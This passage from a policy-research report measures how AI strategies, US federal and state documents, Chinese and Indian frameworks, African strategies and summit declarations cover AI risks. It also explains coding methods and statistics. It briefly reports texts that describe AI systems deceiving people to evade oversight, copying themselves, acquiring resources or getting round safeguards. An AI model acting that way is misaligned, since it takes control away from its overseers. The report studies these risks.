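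Agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the chosen model on more than 950. "Governance failure" was among the most covered risks in the results. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* later warned that the model had not applied that category well enough for the result to be usable. It also found that the model tended to label text as covering a risk when it merely contained governance language. Hung and colleagues state explicitly that describing a governance structure doesn't count unless the text explains how it might fail. The category still ranked second of 24 in their data, with 267 documents, and it is hard to tell how much of that is due to the earlier error.

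This invented sentence shows how the methods differ: "AI must treat people fairly, and they must always be able to switch it off."

| Method | What it needs | Likely result for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword dictionary | A tested word list for each category and language | Finds bias through "fairly", misses loss of control |
| Topic model | Many long documents, a number of topics, people to name them | Too short to code reliably, perhaps a general "ethics" topic |
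| Word embeddings | A large body of text, model sentences, a cut-off | Close to both categories, perhaps also to rules on household appliances |
| Language model | A clear codebook and a sample coded by people | Can find both, if the codebook counts a safeguard as a mention of the risk |

The condition in the last row is a problem for official texts, which often call for "human oversight" without mentioning what might happen if it is missing.

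### Share, spread and co-occurrence

Once every passage has its codes, three formulas describe different aspects of merging. The first gives the attention share of category i:

sᵢ = nᵢ / Σn

Here nᵢ is the number of mentions of that category, and Σn is the total for all categories. A share of 0 means the drafters never mention the risk, and a share of 1 means they mention no other risk.

Entropy measures how evenly the mentions are spread:

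H = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ

Entropy is 0 when all mentions fall in one category and reaches its maximum, the natural logarithm of the number of categories, when all categories have equal shares. That maximum is about 1.39 for four categories and 3.18 for the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository, so values are comparable only between studies that use the same list of categories. Entropy measures how broadly a text covers the categories but not which risks it covers, so a text entirely on bias and a text entirely on loss of control both score 0.

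Neither measure registers whether two risks appear together or in separate chapters. Co-occurrence lift does:

lift = P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))

The lift of two risks is P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)), where P(i) is the share of passages that mention risk i and P(i, j) is the share that mention both i and j. Chance alone would produce a lift of 1. A higher value means drafters tend to mention the two risks together, and a lower value means they tend to mention them separately. For example, if bias appears in 20 of 100 passages and loss of control in 10, we would expect 2 passages to mention both by chance. If 8 do, the lift is 4.

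Lift can reverse the ranking that plain percentages give. Hung and colleagues report that 20% of the federal documents on fraud mention finance, while 44% of those on false information mention national security. But finance appears in 93 of the 684 documents and national security in 415. Dividing each percentage by the topic's share of all the documents gives a lift of about 1.5 for fraud and finance, and about 0.7 for false information and national security. Finance therefore appears with fraud more often than expected by chance, despite the lower percentage.

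Lift is unstable when categories are rare. Two risks that each appear once in 100 passages, in the same passage, have a lift of 100. Lift is also useless for comparing whole declarations if every declaration mentions both risks, because it is then always 1. And a high lift can come from either a list that merges two risks or a sentence that contrasts them.

The following two texts are invented. Text A is a narrow declaration, and text B is a broader one on the same subject.

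| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 600 | 2,000 |
| Mentions of loss of control | 6 | 8 |
| Mentions of misuse | 6 | 8 |
| Mentions of bias | 0 | 12 |
| Mentions of disinformation | 0 | 12 |
| All risk mentions | 12 | 40 |
| Share for loss of control | 50% | 20% |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| Mentions of loss of control per 1,000 words | 10 | 4 |

The share for loss of control falls from 50% in text A to 20% in the broader text B, although the number of mentions rises from 6 to 8. Someone who reads only one page of text B will probably see less about loss of control than in text A, but an official who searches for every commitment on the subject may find more. A study needs to report both numbers, because the share alone would support the claim that the broader text dilutes the subject, while the count alone would contradict it.

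### Why counts can mislead

A passing mention and a binding duty each add 1 to the count, so "We note the risk of losing control of AI" would score the same as "Developers must prove each year that they can shut their models down". Hung and colleagues therefore also score depth. A risk gets a low score for a brief mention and a high one only if the document sets out clear measures against it, typically in a paragraph or more. Of the 38 documents that mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, only 10 reached the higher score. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) uses a finer scale for 21 laws, frameworks and similar instruments: 0 for no mention, 1 for a reference, 2 for some provisions against the risk, and 3 for provisions with enforcement. Such scales need more judgement than a count, so coders will disagree more often.

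Diplomats also reuse phrases that governments have already accepted, because reopening an old compromise can take days of negotiation. If five declarations contain the same sentence about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, a program counts five mentions, though governments may have argued about the wording only once. The repetition also inflates lift for any risks named in that sentence. A researcher can mark passages copied from earlier texts and report results with and without them. Deleting them entirely would be wrong, since governments may have argued over whether to keep them. A phrase that disappears from one summit to the next may be more informative than one that survives, but counting phrases in the new text alone won't detect it.

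Translation can move a passage from one category to another. The Spanish *seguridad*, like the Chinese *anquan*, covers both safety and security. A dictionary that separates the two in English cannot do so in Spanish or Chinese, so counts can differ between official versions of the same resolution. Many studies avoid the problem by excluding other languages. For example, the tool that Yelizarova describes accepted only documents in English. Saeri and colleagues instead had a fluent reader search seven Chinese documents by hand. A safer approach is to define each category by the harm it describes, have a fluent reader code the original, and compare the result with the coding of the English version.

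### A coding rule for declarations

Declarations are few and short enough for people to read in full, so a small set of questions is more useful than a large dictionary. Two coders should answer these three questions separately, with "yes", "no" or "unclear", and copy out the words that support each answer.

1. **Do the signatories name catastrophic harm?** "Yes" requires harm from AI on a very large scale, such as mass casualties, or a plain equivalent such as "catastrophic" or "existential". "Significant risks" is not enough.
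2. **Do they name loss of control?** "Yes" requires AI systems acting outside human direction, or people being unable to correct or stop them. A general call for human oversight is a "no", because it may refer to an official checking a benefits decision. A vaguer phrase about "control" is "unclear".
3. **Do they attach an action to either?** "Yes" requires something that the signatories undertake to do, such as funding research, running tests or setting a limit, and a clear link to the harm. "Recognise", "welcome" and "affirm" do not count. An action on "AI safety" counts only if the text defines that term to include one of the two harms. Coders answer separately for each harm.

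The questions are independent. A declaration that warns of mass deaths from AI-designed pathogens gets "yes" for catastrophic harm and "no" for loss of control. The invented sentence "We recognise that people may be unable to stop advanced AI, and will fund shared tests of shutdown methods" gets "yes" for loss of control and for naming an action to address it, but "no" for catastrophic harm, because it does not mention the size of the damage.

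Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range when some texts are unclear, instead of counting them all as "no" to get a tidy result. Coders count every unclear text as "no" for the low end and as "yes" for the high end. If 4 of 10 declarations clearly name loss of control and 2 are unclear, the range is 40% to 60%. When the range is too wide to answer the question, coders can tighten the definitions and code all ten declarations again. Some of the ambiguity may be deliberate, though, since vague wording often allowed governments to sign.

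## What national strategies and government documents stress

The only subject that all the early national AI strategies covered was how to train, attract and keep workers with AI skills. Researchers who compared those strategies sorted them by what governments planned to do rather than by the risks the strategies named, so their results are of limited use for studying how the strategies grouped risks together.

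### Strategies sorted by theme

*The state's role in governing artificial intelligence*, the 2023 study that combined a topic model with hand coding, covers strategies from 2017 to 2021. The researchers found 41, then dropped seven with no English text and three that covered more than AI. In the remaining 31, they marked the passages about what the government would do and sorted them into 13 functions. All 31 strategies dealt with human capital, 24 with ethics, 24 with regulation and eight with national security.

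The researchers then grouped the functions into three themes. "Development" covers research, infrastructure and the use of AI in public services, "promotion" covers skills, public awareness and help for companies, and "control" covers ethics, regulation, data and national security. They averaged the proportions from hand coding and a topic model, then labelled each country by its largest theme. The margin could be narrow, as it was for Lithuania. Hand coding gave the country 20% development, 40% control and 40% promotion, while the topic model gave 34%, 29% and 35%. Promotion led control by 37.5% to 34.5% on average, so Lithuania joined the UK and the US in the promotion group. Most EU countries in the study were in the control group, and China, Japan and South Korea were in the development group.

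None of the 13 functions is a risk, and none is reserved for catastrophic risk. A plan to open public data to AI developers and a plan to keep people able to shut down advanced AI would both count as control. If a government dropped the second plan and expanded the first, the government's score might not change. The hand coding also covered only government actions, so it could miss a long warning about catastrophe if no proposed action came with it.

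Antoine and Chalmers, who run the open-access AI policy database x.Machina, compared newer strategies in *How countries write their AI futures*. In 2026 they took the most recent strategy from each of 56 countries and scored it on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring does not depend on keywords, so two strategies with different vocabulary can get similar scores, but they explain little about how they turned a passage into a score. A clustering program then put countries with similar scores together, which produced four groups.

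| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | US, UK, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh |
| Balanced (ethics and regulation) | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia |
| Balanced (economic and public) | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia |
| Low-salience (ethics and regulation) | Finland, United Arab Emirates, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi |

Antoine and Chalmers used the clusters to argue against the common view that countries follow an American, a European or a Chinese model, and the mix of countries in the clusters supports them. But none of their eight themes is specific to catastrophic risk either. A passage about AI-designed pathogens might raise a strategy's score for ethics, for regulation or for neither. Germany and Saudi Arabia share a cluster, but they may or may not worry about the same dangers. Catastrophic risk is missing from both studies'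 results because the researchers did not look for it separately, so the results do not show how often governments mention it.

How a country is classified also depends on the themes and the document chosen. The topic model classed more than 70% of Sweden's strategy as control, yet Antoine and Chalmers put Sweden in the growth-oriented cluster. An earlier comparison of 34 countries, Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, gave Sweden and the United Arab Emirates identical profiles on six attributes, such as data management, but the 2026 clusters separate them. Some of these differences may reflect real changes, since governments revise their strategies. For the US, Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 AI Action Plan, but note that the government's shorter legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have placed the country differently.

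### Risks in the AGORA archive

CSET's AGORA archive allows a more direct test because researchers have coded its documents by risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* covers more than 1,000 documents from a March 23, 2026 snapshot of the archive. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the language model chosen in a pilot, rated how fully each document covers each of the 24 risk subdomains in the MIT repository.

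The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the subdomains covered by the most documents are security vulnerabilities in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The result for governance failure is doubtful because the model had trouble with that category. The fewest documents cover AI welfare, risks from interactions between AI systems, the devaluation of human effort, the centralization of power, and environmental harm. Loss of control and dangerous capabilities are in neither list.

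Hung and colleagues give counts for the archive's 684 US federal documents, dated from January 2020 to January 2026. Security vulnerabilities appear in the most documents, 332. Dangerous capabilities appear in 123 (18%) and rank ninth of 24 risk subdomains, just ahead of the subdomain covering weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm, with 112. AI pursuing its own goals, the nearest match for loss of control, appears in 38 (6%), level with toxic content and environmental harm.

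The federal documents contain 2,628 mentions of risks, counting each risk once per document. An equal split would give each subdomain about 4.2%. Dangerous capabilities account for 4.7% of mentions, weapons and cyberattacks for 4.3%, and AI pursuing its own goals for 1.4%, about a third of an equal share. Unfair discrimination appears in 87 documents, fewer than either dangerous capabilities or weapons, so by this measure of attention the documents don't favour bias over catastrophe.

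A risk that many documents mention may still get little detail. Only 22% of the documents that mention security vulnerabilities set out clear measures against them, compared with 43% for weapons and cyberattacks and 33% for dangerous capabilities. No subdomain reaches 50%. Hung and colleagues suggest that some of this brevity may be deliberate, to leave regulators room to adapt, and some may be symbolic, with officials naming a risk but giving nobody the task of addressing it, though readers can't tell which from the length of a passage.

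The count also depends on what is treated as one document. One item that Hung and colleagues mention is section 14 of a flood-forecasting act, about research fellowships at the National Weather Service. Splitting a long act into sections separates risks that appear together in the full act, while a bill kept whole counts once, however many risks it covers. AGORA also leaves out secret documents and most laws that apply to AI without being about it. For example, a ban on biological weapons would not be counted, even though it covers weapons made with AI's help.

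The MIT AI Risk Initiative is still systematically validating the model's coding, but other evidence also suggests that coverage is shallow. Across 21 instruments and 29 risks, Franklin found an average coverage score of 0.64 out of 3. Economic and societal risks scored lowest, and companies' own rules had the best coverage of risks relevant to frontier AI. Government documents cover catastrophic risk thinly, but they also give little coverage to many of the risks that supposedly crowd it out.

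### US state committees and the research literature

American state governments show a different pattern. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Regulating AI* that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and 18 of these had published reports of 5 to 100 pages. The researchers coded every explicit mention of a risk in the 18 reports. A warning that personal data might leak counted, but "data privacy is important" did not. One researcher then matched each mention to the MIT subdomains, and the team compared the results with the 65 publications in the March 2025 version of the MIT repository.

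They tested the difference with a chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

O is the number of times one of the two sources mentions a risk, and E is the number expected if the reports and the literature spread their mentions over the 24 risks in the same proportions. The result was χ² = 40.04, with p = 0.015, which means that if the two sources did not differ, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 1.5% of the time.

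The most striking gap was in coverage of AI pursuing its own goals, which appeared in 48% of the publications but none of the 18 state reports. Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm appeared in 57% of the publications but only three of the state reports. Migineishvili and colleagues concluded that the committees significantly underemphasized "high-risk, low-likelihood scenarios", presumably meaning unlikely scenarios that would cause great harm.

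That phrase combines two different categories of risk. Experts dispute whether loss of control will happen, but criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, so the second category is not low-likelihood. Grouping it with hypothetical takeovers hides the more surprising omission, which is that most committees did not mention a danger that already exists.

The statistics are also weaker for weapons and cyberattacks than for AI pursuing its own goals. The published percentages are enough to rebuild the test. If the committees had spread their mentions as the literature did, about five reports would have mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, but none did. The standardized residual, which measures the distance from the expected number, is about −2.3 for AI pursuing its own goals and about −1.4 for weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers treated anything beyond 1.28 in either direction as significant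 at 90% confidence, but a two-sided test at that level needs 1.64, and only the result for AI pursuing its own goals passes that threshold.

The risk that AI may work less well for some groups of people contributes the most to the test statistic, about 12 of its 40 points. Half the committees' reports mentioned this risk, compared with 17% of the publications. The risk of AI pursuing its own goals adds only about 6 points. The test also treats every mention as independent, although each report supplied about six on average, so the p-value is probably too small.

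Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal by design. The repository consists of publications that set out to classify AI risks, while many committees wanted to find uses for AI. Eleven of the 18 committees gave economic growth as a motive. When the researchers scored how fully each report discussed benefits and risks, they gave government services 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks. For agriculture, the committees described benefits but no risks.

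A committee's remit and the people it hears from may explain much of what its report stresses. States run schools and police forces and regulate many employers, while weapons are largely a federal matter. Eleven of the 18 state reports mentioned unfair discrimination and only two mentioned dangerous capabilities, whereas in the federal documents dangerous capabilities ranked higher. People coded the state reports and a model coded the federal ones, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the division of work between the two levels of government. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups. Committees that heard from other people might have written about other risks under the same broad label of "responsible AI".

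### Coverage against expert concern

The study of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues provides another comparison, since it used the same 24 subdomains. The experts came from 37 countries and answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. For each risk they knew well, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

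The table compares their estimates with the coverage found by Hung and colleagues and Migineishvili and colleagues. It includes the five risks with the highest average severity, plus AI pursuing its own goals. The last column gives the chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 if nobody takes new measures.

| Risk | Share of 684 federal documents | Number of 18 state reports | Experts' average estimate |
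|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 18% | 2 | 21.5% |
| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 16% | 3 | 21.0% |
| Centralization of power | 3% | 3 | 18.0% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 6% | 0 | about 17% |
| Competitive dynamics | 37% | 1 | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 13% | 8 | 12.8% |

In the federal documents, the widest gap is for the centralization of power, which only 21 documents mention and only one treats in detail. The next widest is for AI pursuing its own goals. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead, gets far more mentions than anything else in the table. Some of these mentions may be false positives, because federal texts often discuss competition with China as a reason to build faster, and a model that tends to over-count could misclassify such passages as warnings.

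The experts' ranking is less firm than a numbered list suggests. Average severity scores for the top five risks range only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. The 95% intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) overlap, and so do the first two categories in the table. Saeri and colleagues warn that their groupings may hide distinctions, because "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone user with a commercial chatbot.

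Even a large and certain gap between documents and experts would not show that merging risks caused it. If nine laws dealt only with privacy and a tenth only with loss of control, loss of control would get 10% of the attention even though no law merged anything. The real federal documents also tend to cover few risks. They mention fewer than four of the 24 subdomains on average, so much of the neglect must come from documents that never mention a risk, rather than from long lists in which it gets little attention.

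Timing is another explanation. The experts answered in late 2025, but some of the federal documents date from 2020, before ChatGPT was released. A severe risk also doesn't always call for more AI-specific text, because an older law may already cover it or officials may not know what to require. Saeri and colleagues asked how the experts' estimates would change if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective steps, but not which steps would work. The experts lowered their estimated chance of catastrophe to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 9% for AI pursuing its own goals. These lower estimates are a reason to give both risks more attention, but they don't show why the two get so little now.

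The panel may also rate the dangers too high, because the experts chose which risks they knew well enough to rate, and people who study a danger tend to worry about it. In addition, 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and an official in another region could read the same evidence and reasonably put jobs or fraud first.

Merging risks might still have contributed. Testing this would require comparing documents that group risks differently but are otherwise alike, or following one government's document as its list of risks grows.

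### Loss of control in the Chinese and Indian frameworks

China's internet regulator oversaw the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, first published in September 2024 and revised as version 2.0 a year later. The framework is guidance, not law, and "safety" in its title translates *anquan*, a broader word that also means "security". The first version grouped risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from using it. Version 2.0 added a third group, derivative risks, for wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs.

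Loss of control is in the third group. Its entry describes a future in which AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for power. The same group includes effects on employment, education and social prejudice, which differ from loss of control in almost every respect. Bias appears twice, as a flaw in algorithms and as a social effect. On the five-step scale from merging to separation, bias and loss of control are at step 3 or slightly above, because each has its own short entry but the entries are not ranked by importance.

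Version 2.0 lists more risks than the first version but also puts more emphasis on loss of control, the most extreme of them, contrary to what the dilution claim predicts. It adds a guiding principle that calls for trustworthy applications and the prevention of loss of control, and its principles for trustworthy AI include ultimate human control. However, one pair of documents is weak evidence. Chinese officials may have become more worried about advanced AI that year for unrelated reasons, and they might have written even more about it in a narrower text.

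The Chinese framework also uses "loss of control" to mean losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. This is a misuse risk, since extremists could use AI to learn how to make them. A keyword search for the phrase would count both uses and exaggerate how much the framework says about AI systems escaping human direction.

An appendix grades risk by a system's capability, the setting in which people use it and how widely they use it. This is more than most official texts provide, but it ranks particular uses of AI rather than types of risk. A reader could use it to rank a model that runs a power grid above one that recommends films, but not to decide whether loss of control matters more than bias.

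India's *AI Governance Guidelines*, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released in November 2025, name loss of control as one of six kinds of risk. The others are malicious use, bias and discrimination, failures of transparency, systemic risks, and threats to national security. The list mixes causes, harms and victims. Disinformation can fall under malicious use when it is a deepfake, or under national security when it is part of a foreign campaign. The guidelines use "systemic risk" in yet another sense, to mean disruption of the supply of AI through market concentration, political instability abroad or changes in regulation.

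The document puts loss of control on the same level as bias and explains each in a few words, so the pair is at step 2 or 3. One of its seven guiding principles is "innovation over restraint", and it recommends relying mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures for now.

The drafters also want India to assess risks by evidence of actual harm in the country. That rule may affect priorities more than their list of risks does. Deepfakes and biased decisions harm people and leave records, whereas loss of control has so far appeared only in partial forms, mostly in laboratories. Loss of control will therefore rank low in an assessment based on actual harm, even if the drafters give it its own chapter.

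### African governments that do not build frontier AI

Most governments regulate and buy advanced AI without having companies that build it. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied 13 African countries in this position that have national strategies or policy frameworks, plus the African Union. They also read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026. They judged the texts too few and too varied for a topic model, so they read each one in full and rated its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and the detail of its plans.

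All 14 strategies were rated "high" for development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's were rated "high" for safety, and six were rated "low": those of Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania. Speeches did not always match strategies. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its leaders' statements scored low. In 2026, the country's broadcaster quoted Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed as saying, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

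When African governments did write about risks, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Nigeria's strategy sorts risks into explicit categories and includes a formal method for assessing them. Kenya's also covers the power of large platforms and "data colonialism", the extraction of a country's data by foreign companies. Iluobe and Selvan found little about the concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology or the dangers of increasingly capable frontier systems.

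Their measure also merges separate issues. "Safety" covers ethics, governance and risk management, so Nigeria's high rating does not mean that its strategy deals with loss of control. Their term for the neglected risks, "structural safety", covers both companies gaining too much power and AI systems pursuing harmful goals. A government could write at length about corporate power without mentioning harmful AI goals, and Kenya comes close to this with its concern about platform power.

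One explanation is that governments short of electricity, doctors and teachers leave distant dangers for later. Iluobe and Selvan partly agree, but object that disinformation and surveillance are already causing harm in Africa, and that dependence on foreign systems becomes harder to reverse each year. They also point out that familiar harms have visible victims and fit existing laws, while a ministry may not know what to do about concentration of power even if it takes the danger seriously.

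None of these explanations depends on risks being merged into one list. African governments gave frontier risks little space even in their own national documents, where they didn't have to negotiate a shared list. An international declaration limited to weapons and loss of control would leave out most of the dangers those documents discuss.

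## Summit and UN texts compared, from Bletchley to Bridgetown

Two texts from the autumn of 2026 come close to a declaration on a narrow set of risks. In September, 22 leaders signed a call for control of frontier AI. In November, a group of governments and AI companies agreed in Paris on a text that deals mainly with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Governments' earlier joint texts had usually covered many more risks, and a UN summit in Barbados returned to a broad agenda two weeks after the Paris meeting.

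### Ten texts coded by one rule

Following the rule for coding declarations, the table records whether each of ten texts names catastrophic harm, whether it names loss of control, and whether its signatories undertake to act on either. Two of the texts are from Seoul, where leaders and ministers signed different documents. Governments signed seven of the ten. Of the other three, the UN General Assembly adopted one, the Geneva text is a summary of the discussions by two ambassadors, and the Bridgetown call came from a summit whose organisers had planned no negotiated outcome.

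| Text | Umbrella label | Risks named | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control | Main actions | Support | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, Nov. 2023 | "Safe", "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" | Bias, privacy, deceptive content, misuse, issues of control | Yes | Unclear | Support research on frontier AI safety | 28 countries and the EU, later New Zealand | Both |
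| UN resolution 78/265, March 2024 | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" | Discrimination, privacy, false information, digital divides, accidents, malicious use | No | No | Stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Adopted without a vote | Both joined the consensus |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | "Safe, innovative and inclusive" | A "broad range of risks", digital divides | No | No | Cooperate on safety science | 10 countries and the EU | US only |
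| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "Safety, innovation and inclusivity" | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that evades oversight | Unclear | Yes | Work on thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU | US only |
| Paris summit statement, Feb. 2025 | "Inclusive and sustainable" | Digital divides, market concentration, false information, energy use, effects on work | No | No | Build a platform for public-interest AI, study effects on work | About 60 countries and organisations | China only |
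| New Delhi declaration, Feb. 2026 | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" | Unequal access, security, energy demand | No | No | Share tools and knowledge voluntarily | 88 countries and organisations at first | Both |
| Geneva co-chairs' points of convergence, July 2026 | None | Harm to children, threats to human rights, AI divides | No | No | Invest in capacity, cooperate | No signatures, 163 delegations present | Not applicable |
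| Call for Control, Sept. 2026 | "Safety and security" | AI that gets round safeguards and enters real systems | No | Yes | Test models before release, explore an international institution | 22 leaders at first, 32 states and the European Commission by Nov. 20 | Neither at launch |
| Paris Call, Nov. 2026 | "Safety and security" | Cyberattacks, weapons, misalignment, loss of control | Unclear | Yes | Share evaluations, build shutdown mechanisms | 17 states and 10 developers by Nov. 20 | Neither at launch |
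| Bridgetown Call to Action, Nov. 2026 | "AI safety for humanity" | Unmanaged AI risks, unequal capacity | Unclear | Unclear | Begin talks on a risk framework, invest in capacity | No list of signatories reported | Not applicable |

The unequal distribution of AI is the subject that governments have mentioned most consistently in the ten summit and UN texts. All ten mention wider access to AI or help for countries that lack the means to use or govern it. Even the Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, welcomes policies that could help developing countries strengthen their AI capacity. It is also the only text that clearly names catastrophic harm. Three others are unclear on this, so between 10% and 40% of the texts name such harm. For loss of control, the range is 30% to 50%.

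A second coder could reasonably dispute some of these answers. The Call for Control gets "yes" for loss of control because it describes AI systems getting round safeguards and entering real systems without permission. A stricter coder might want a statement that people could not stop the AI systems. The Paris Call gets "unclear" for catastrophic harm because it mentions weapons and "large-scale damages" without specifying how large. The Bridgetown answers are "unclear" because news accounts give the call's demands but not the sentences a coder would need to quote.

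The signatories clearly undertake to act on either harm in only three of the texts. At Bletchley they promised to support research, in Seoul the ministers promised work on risk thresholds, and in Paris in 2026 the developers promised shutdown mechanisms. The Call for Control contains many demands, some of them on governments that signatories lead, but those leaders did not promise any specific step themselves.

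### One broad resolution and two different texts from Seoul

The United States drafted UN resolution 78/265 less than five months after Bletchley. UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* reports that more than 120 other states backed the draft. The Assembly adopted it without a vote (UN General Assembly, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, 2024). The resolution covers only non-military AI and mainly aims to speed up work on the UN's development goals. It treats risks largely as obstacles to that work, and lists discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to reliable information alongside accidents and threats from malicious actors.

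The resolution's firmest demand concerns human rights. As IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, noted, the Assembly called on states and others "to refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. That wording might well cover an AI system that had escaped its operators, but the connection is not explicit. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, this time led by China, on helping countries build AI capacity. It also passed without a vote.

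At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders and ministers took different approaches within two days. The leaders issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). One paragraph, in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, calls for cooperation on the three aims in the title and connects them with democratic values, the rule of law, human rights, privacy and digital divides. That paragraph does not specify which dangers the leaders had in mind.

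The ministers were much more specific the next day. They described "severe risks" from models that could help people make or use chemical or biological weapons, and from models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. This describes loss of control more clearly than the phrase "issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers also planned to develop proposals on risk thresholds in time for the next summit, in France. These thresholds are the levels at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without further safeguards.

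*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) lists ten countries and the EU as signatories of the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU as signatories of the ministers' statement. The numbers differ mostly because South Korea and Britain invited only a small group to the leaders' meeting. China took part on the ministers' day but did not sign. Anyone who coded only the leaders' declaration would wrongly conclude that the Seoul summit had dropped loss of control.

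### Paris and New Delhi turn to work, energy and access

France renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris in February 2025. The signatories called their text a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI "for people and the planet". They added subjects that had little or no place at Bletchley: AI's energy use, its effects on jobs, and the market's concentration in a few companies. They also announced a platform for AI in the public interest and a network to study AI and work.

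The Paris statement kept "safe, secure and trustworthy" in a longer list of adjectives that also included "open", "transparent" and "ethical". The statement contains nothing on catastrophic harm, weapons or AI that evades oversight. In a short passage on trust and safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity. They set none of the thresholds that the ministers in Seoul had planned to discuss.

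Catastrophic risk remained part of the wider summit process, though. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 to inform the Paris meeting, covered both weapons and loss of control. The subject was covered at length in a scientific report while it lost its place in the political statement. A count based only on the statement would miss the report, although the statement is the document the leaders signed.

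About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. A British government spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Britain did join separate Paris statements on sustainable AI and on cybersecurity.

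The US government gave no detailed public reason, and most explanations rely on Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and cautioned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI. Press reports also described American discomfort with the words "inclusive" and "sustainable".

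Judging by their stated reasons, the two governments wanted nearly opposite changes. Britain asked for more about security, which a narrower or more detailed text might have provided. Vance objected to regulation and to the premise of the earlier safety summits, and adding a paragraph on weapons would not have resolved those objections. The governments may also have had reasons they did not state. Critics in Britain suspected that their government was following Washington, which the prime minister's office denied. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that same week, which is at least consistent with the explanation it gave.

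India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration gave even more space to spreading the benefits of AI. Its seven themes include access to computing power and other resources, economic growth, science, skills and energy-efficient systems. The theme closest to those of the earlier summits is "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, which the signatories linked to voluntary industry measures and a shared collection of technical tools. They did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control.

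The New Delhi declaration's first list of supporters had 86 countries, including China, Britain and the United States, and two international organisations. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration contained little for such a government to reject, because its platforms and principles were voluntary and it created no regulator. Unlike the Paris statement, it treated the concern about energy as a matter of efficiency and did not have "sustainable" in its title.

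### Many meanings of safety and transparency in Geneva

The General Assembly had meanwhile created a forum for every member state, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries took part in its first meeting in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The meeting's subjects were at least as broad as the summits'. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres named four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency.

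Guterres used these words differently from the governments at Bletchley. United Nations in India's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that he spoke about safety above all in connection with children. He proposed that companies pledge to test any AI system open to children and to prevent their systems from making sexual images of children. He used "transparency" to mean that AI companies should disclose their systems' carbon, water and land footprints, whereas the Bletchley signatories had used it to mean developers' openness about dangerous capabilities.

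Infosys representative Syed Ahmed gave another example from company practice at the session on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*, he describes an attempt to have an AI model match up rules from different places, which failed on "transparency". He said the international standards body ISO uses the word to mean that a model should be explainable, while the EU's AI Act requires evidence such as system logs. Two governments could therefore both endorse "transparent AI" and require different work from the same company.

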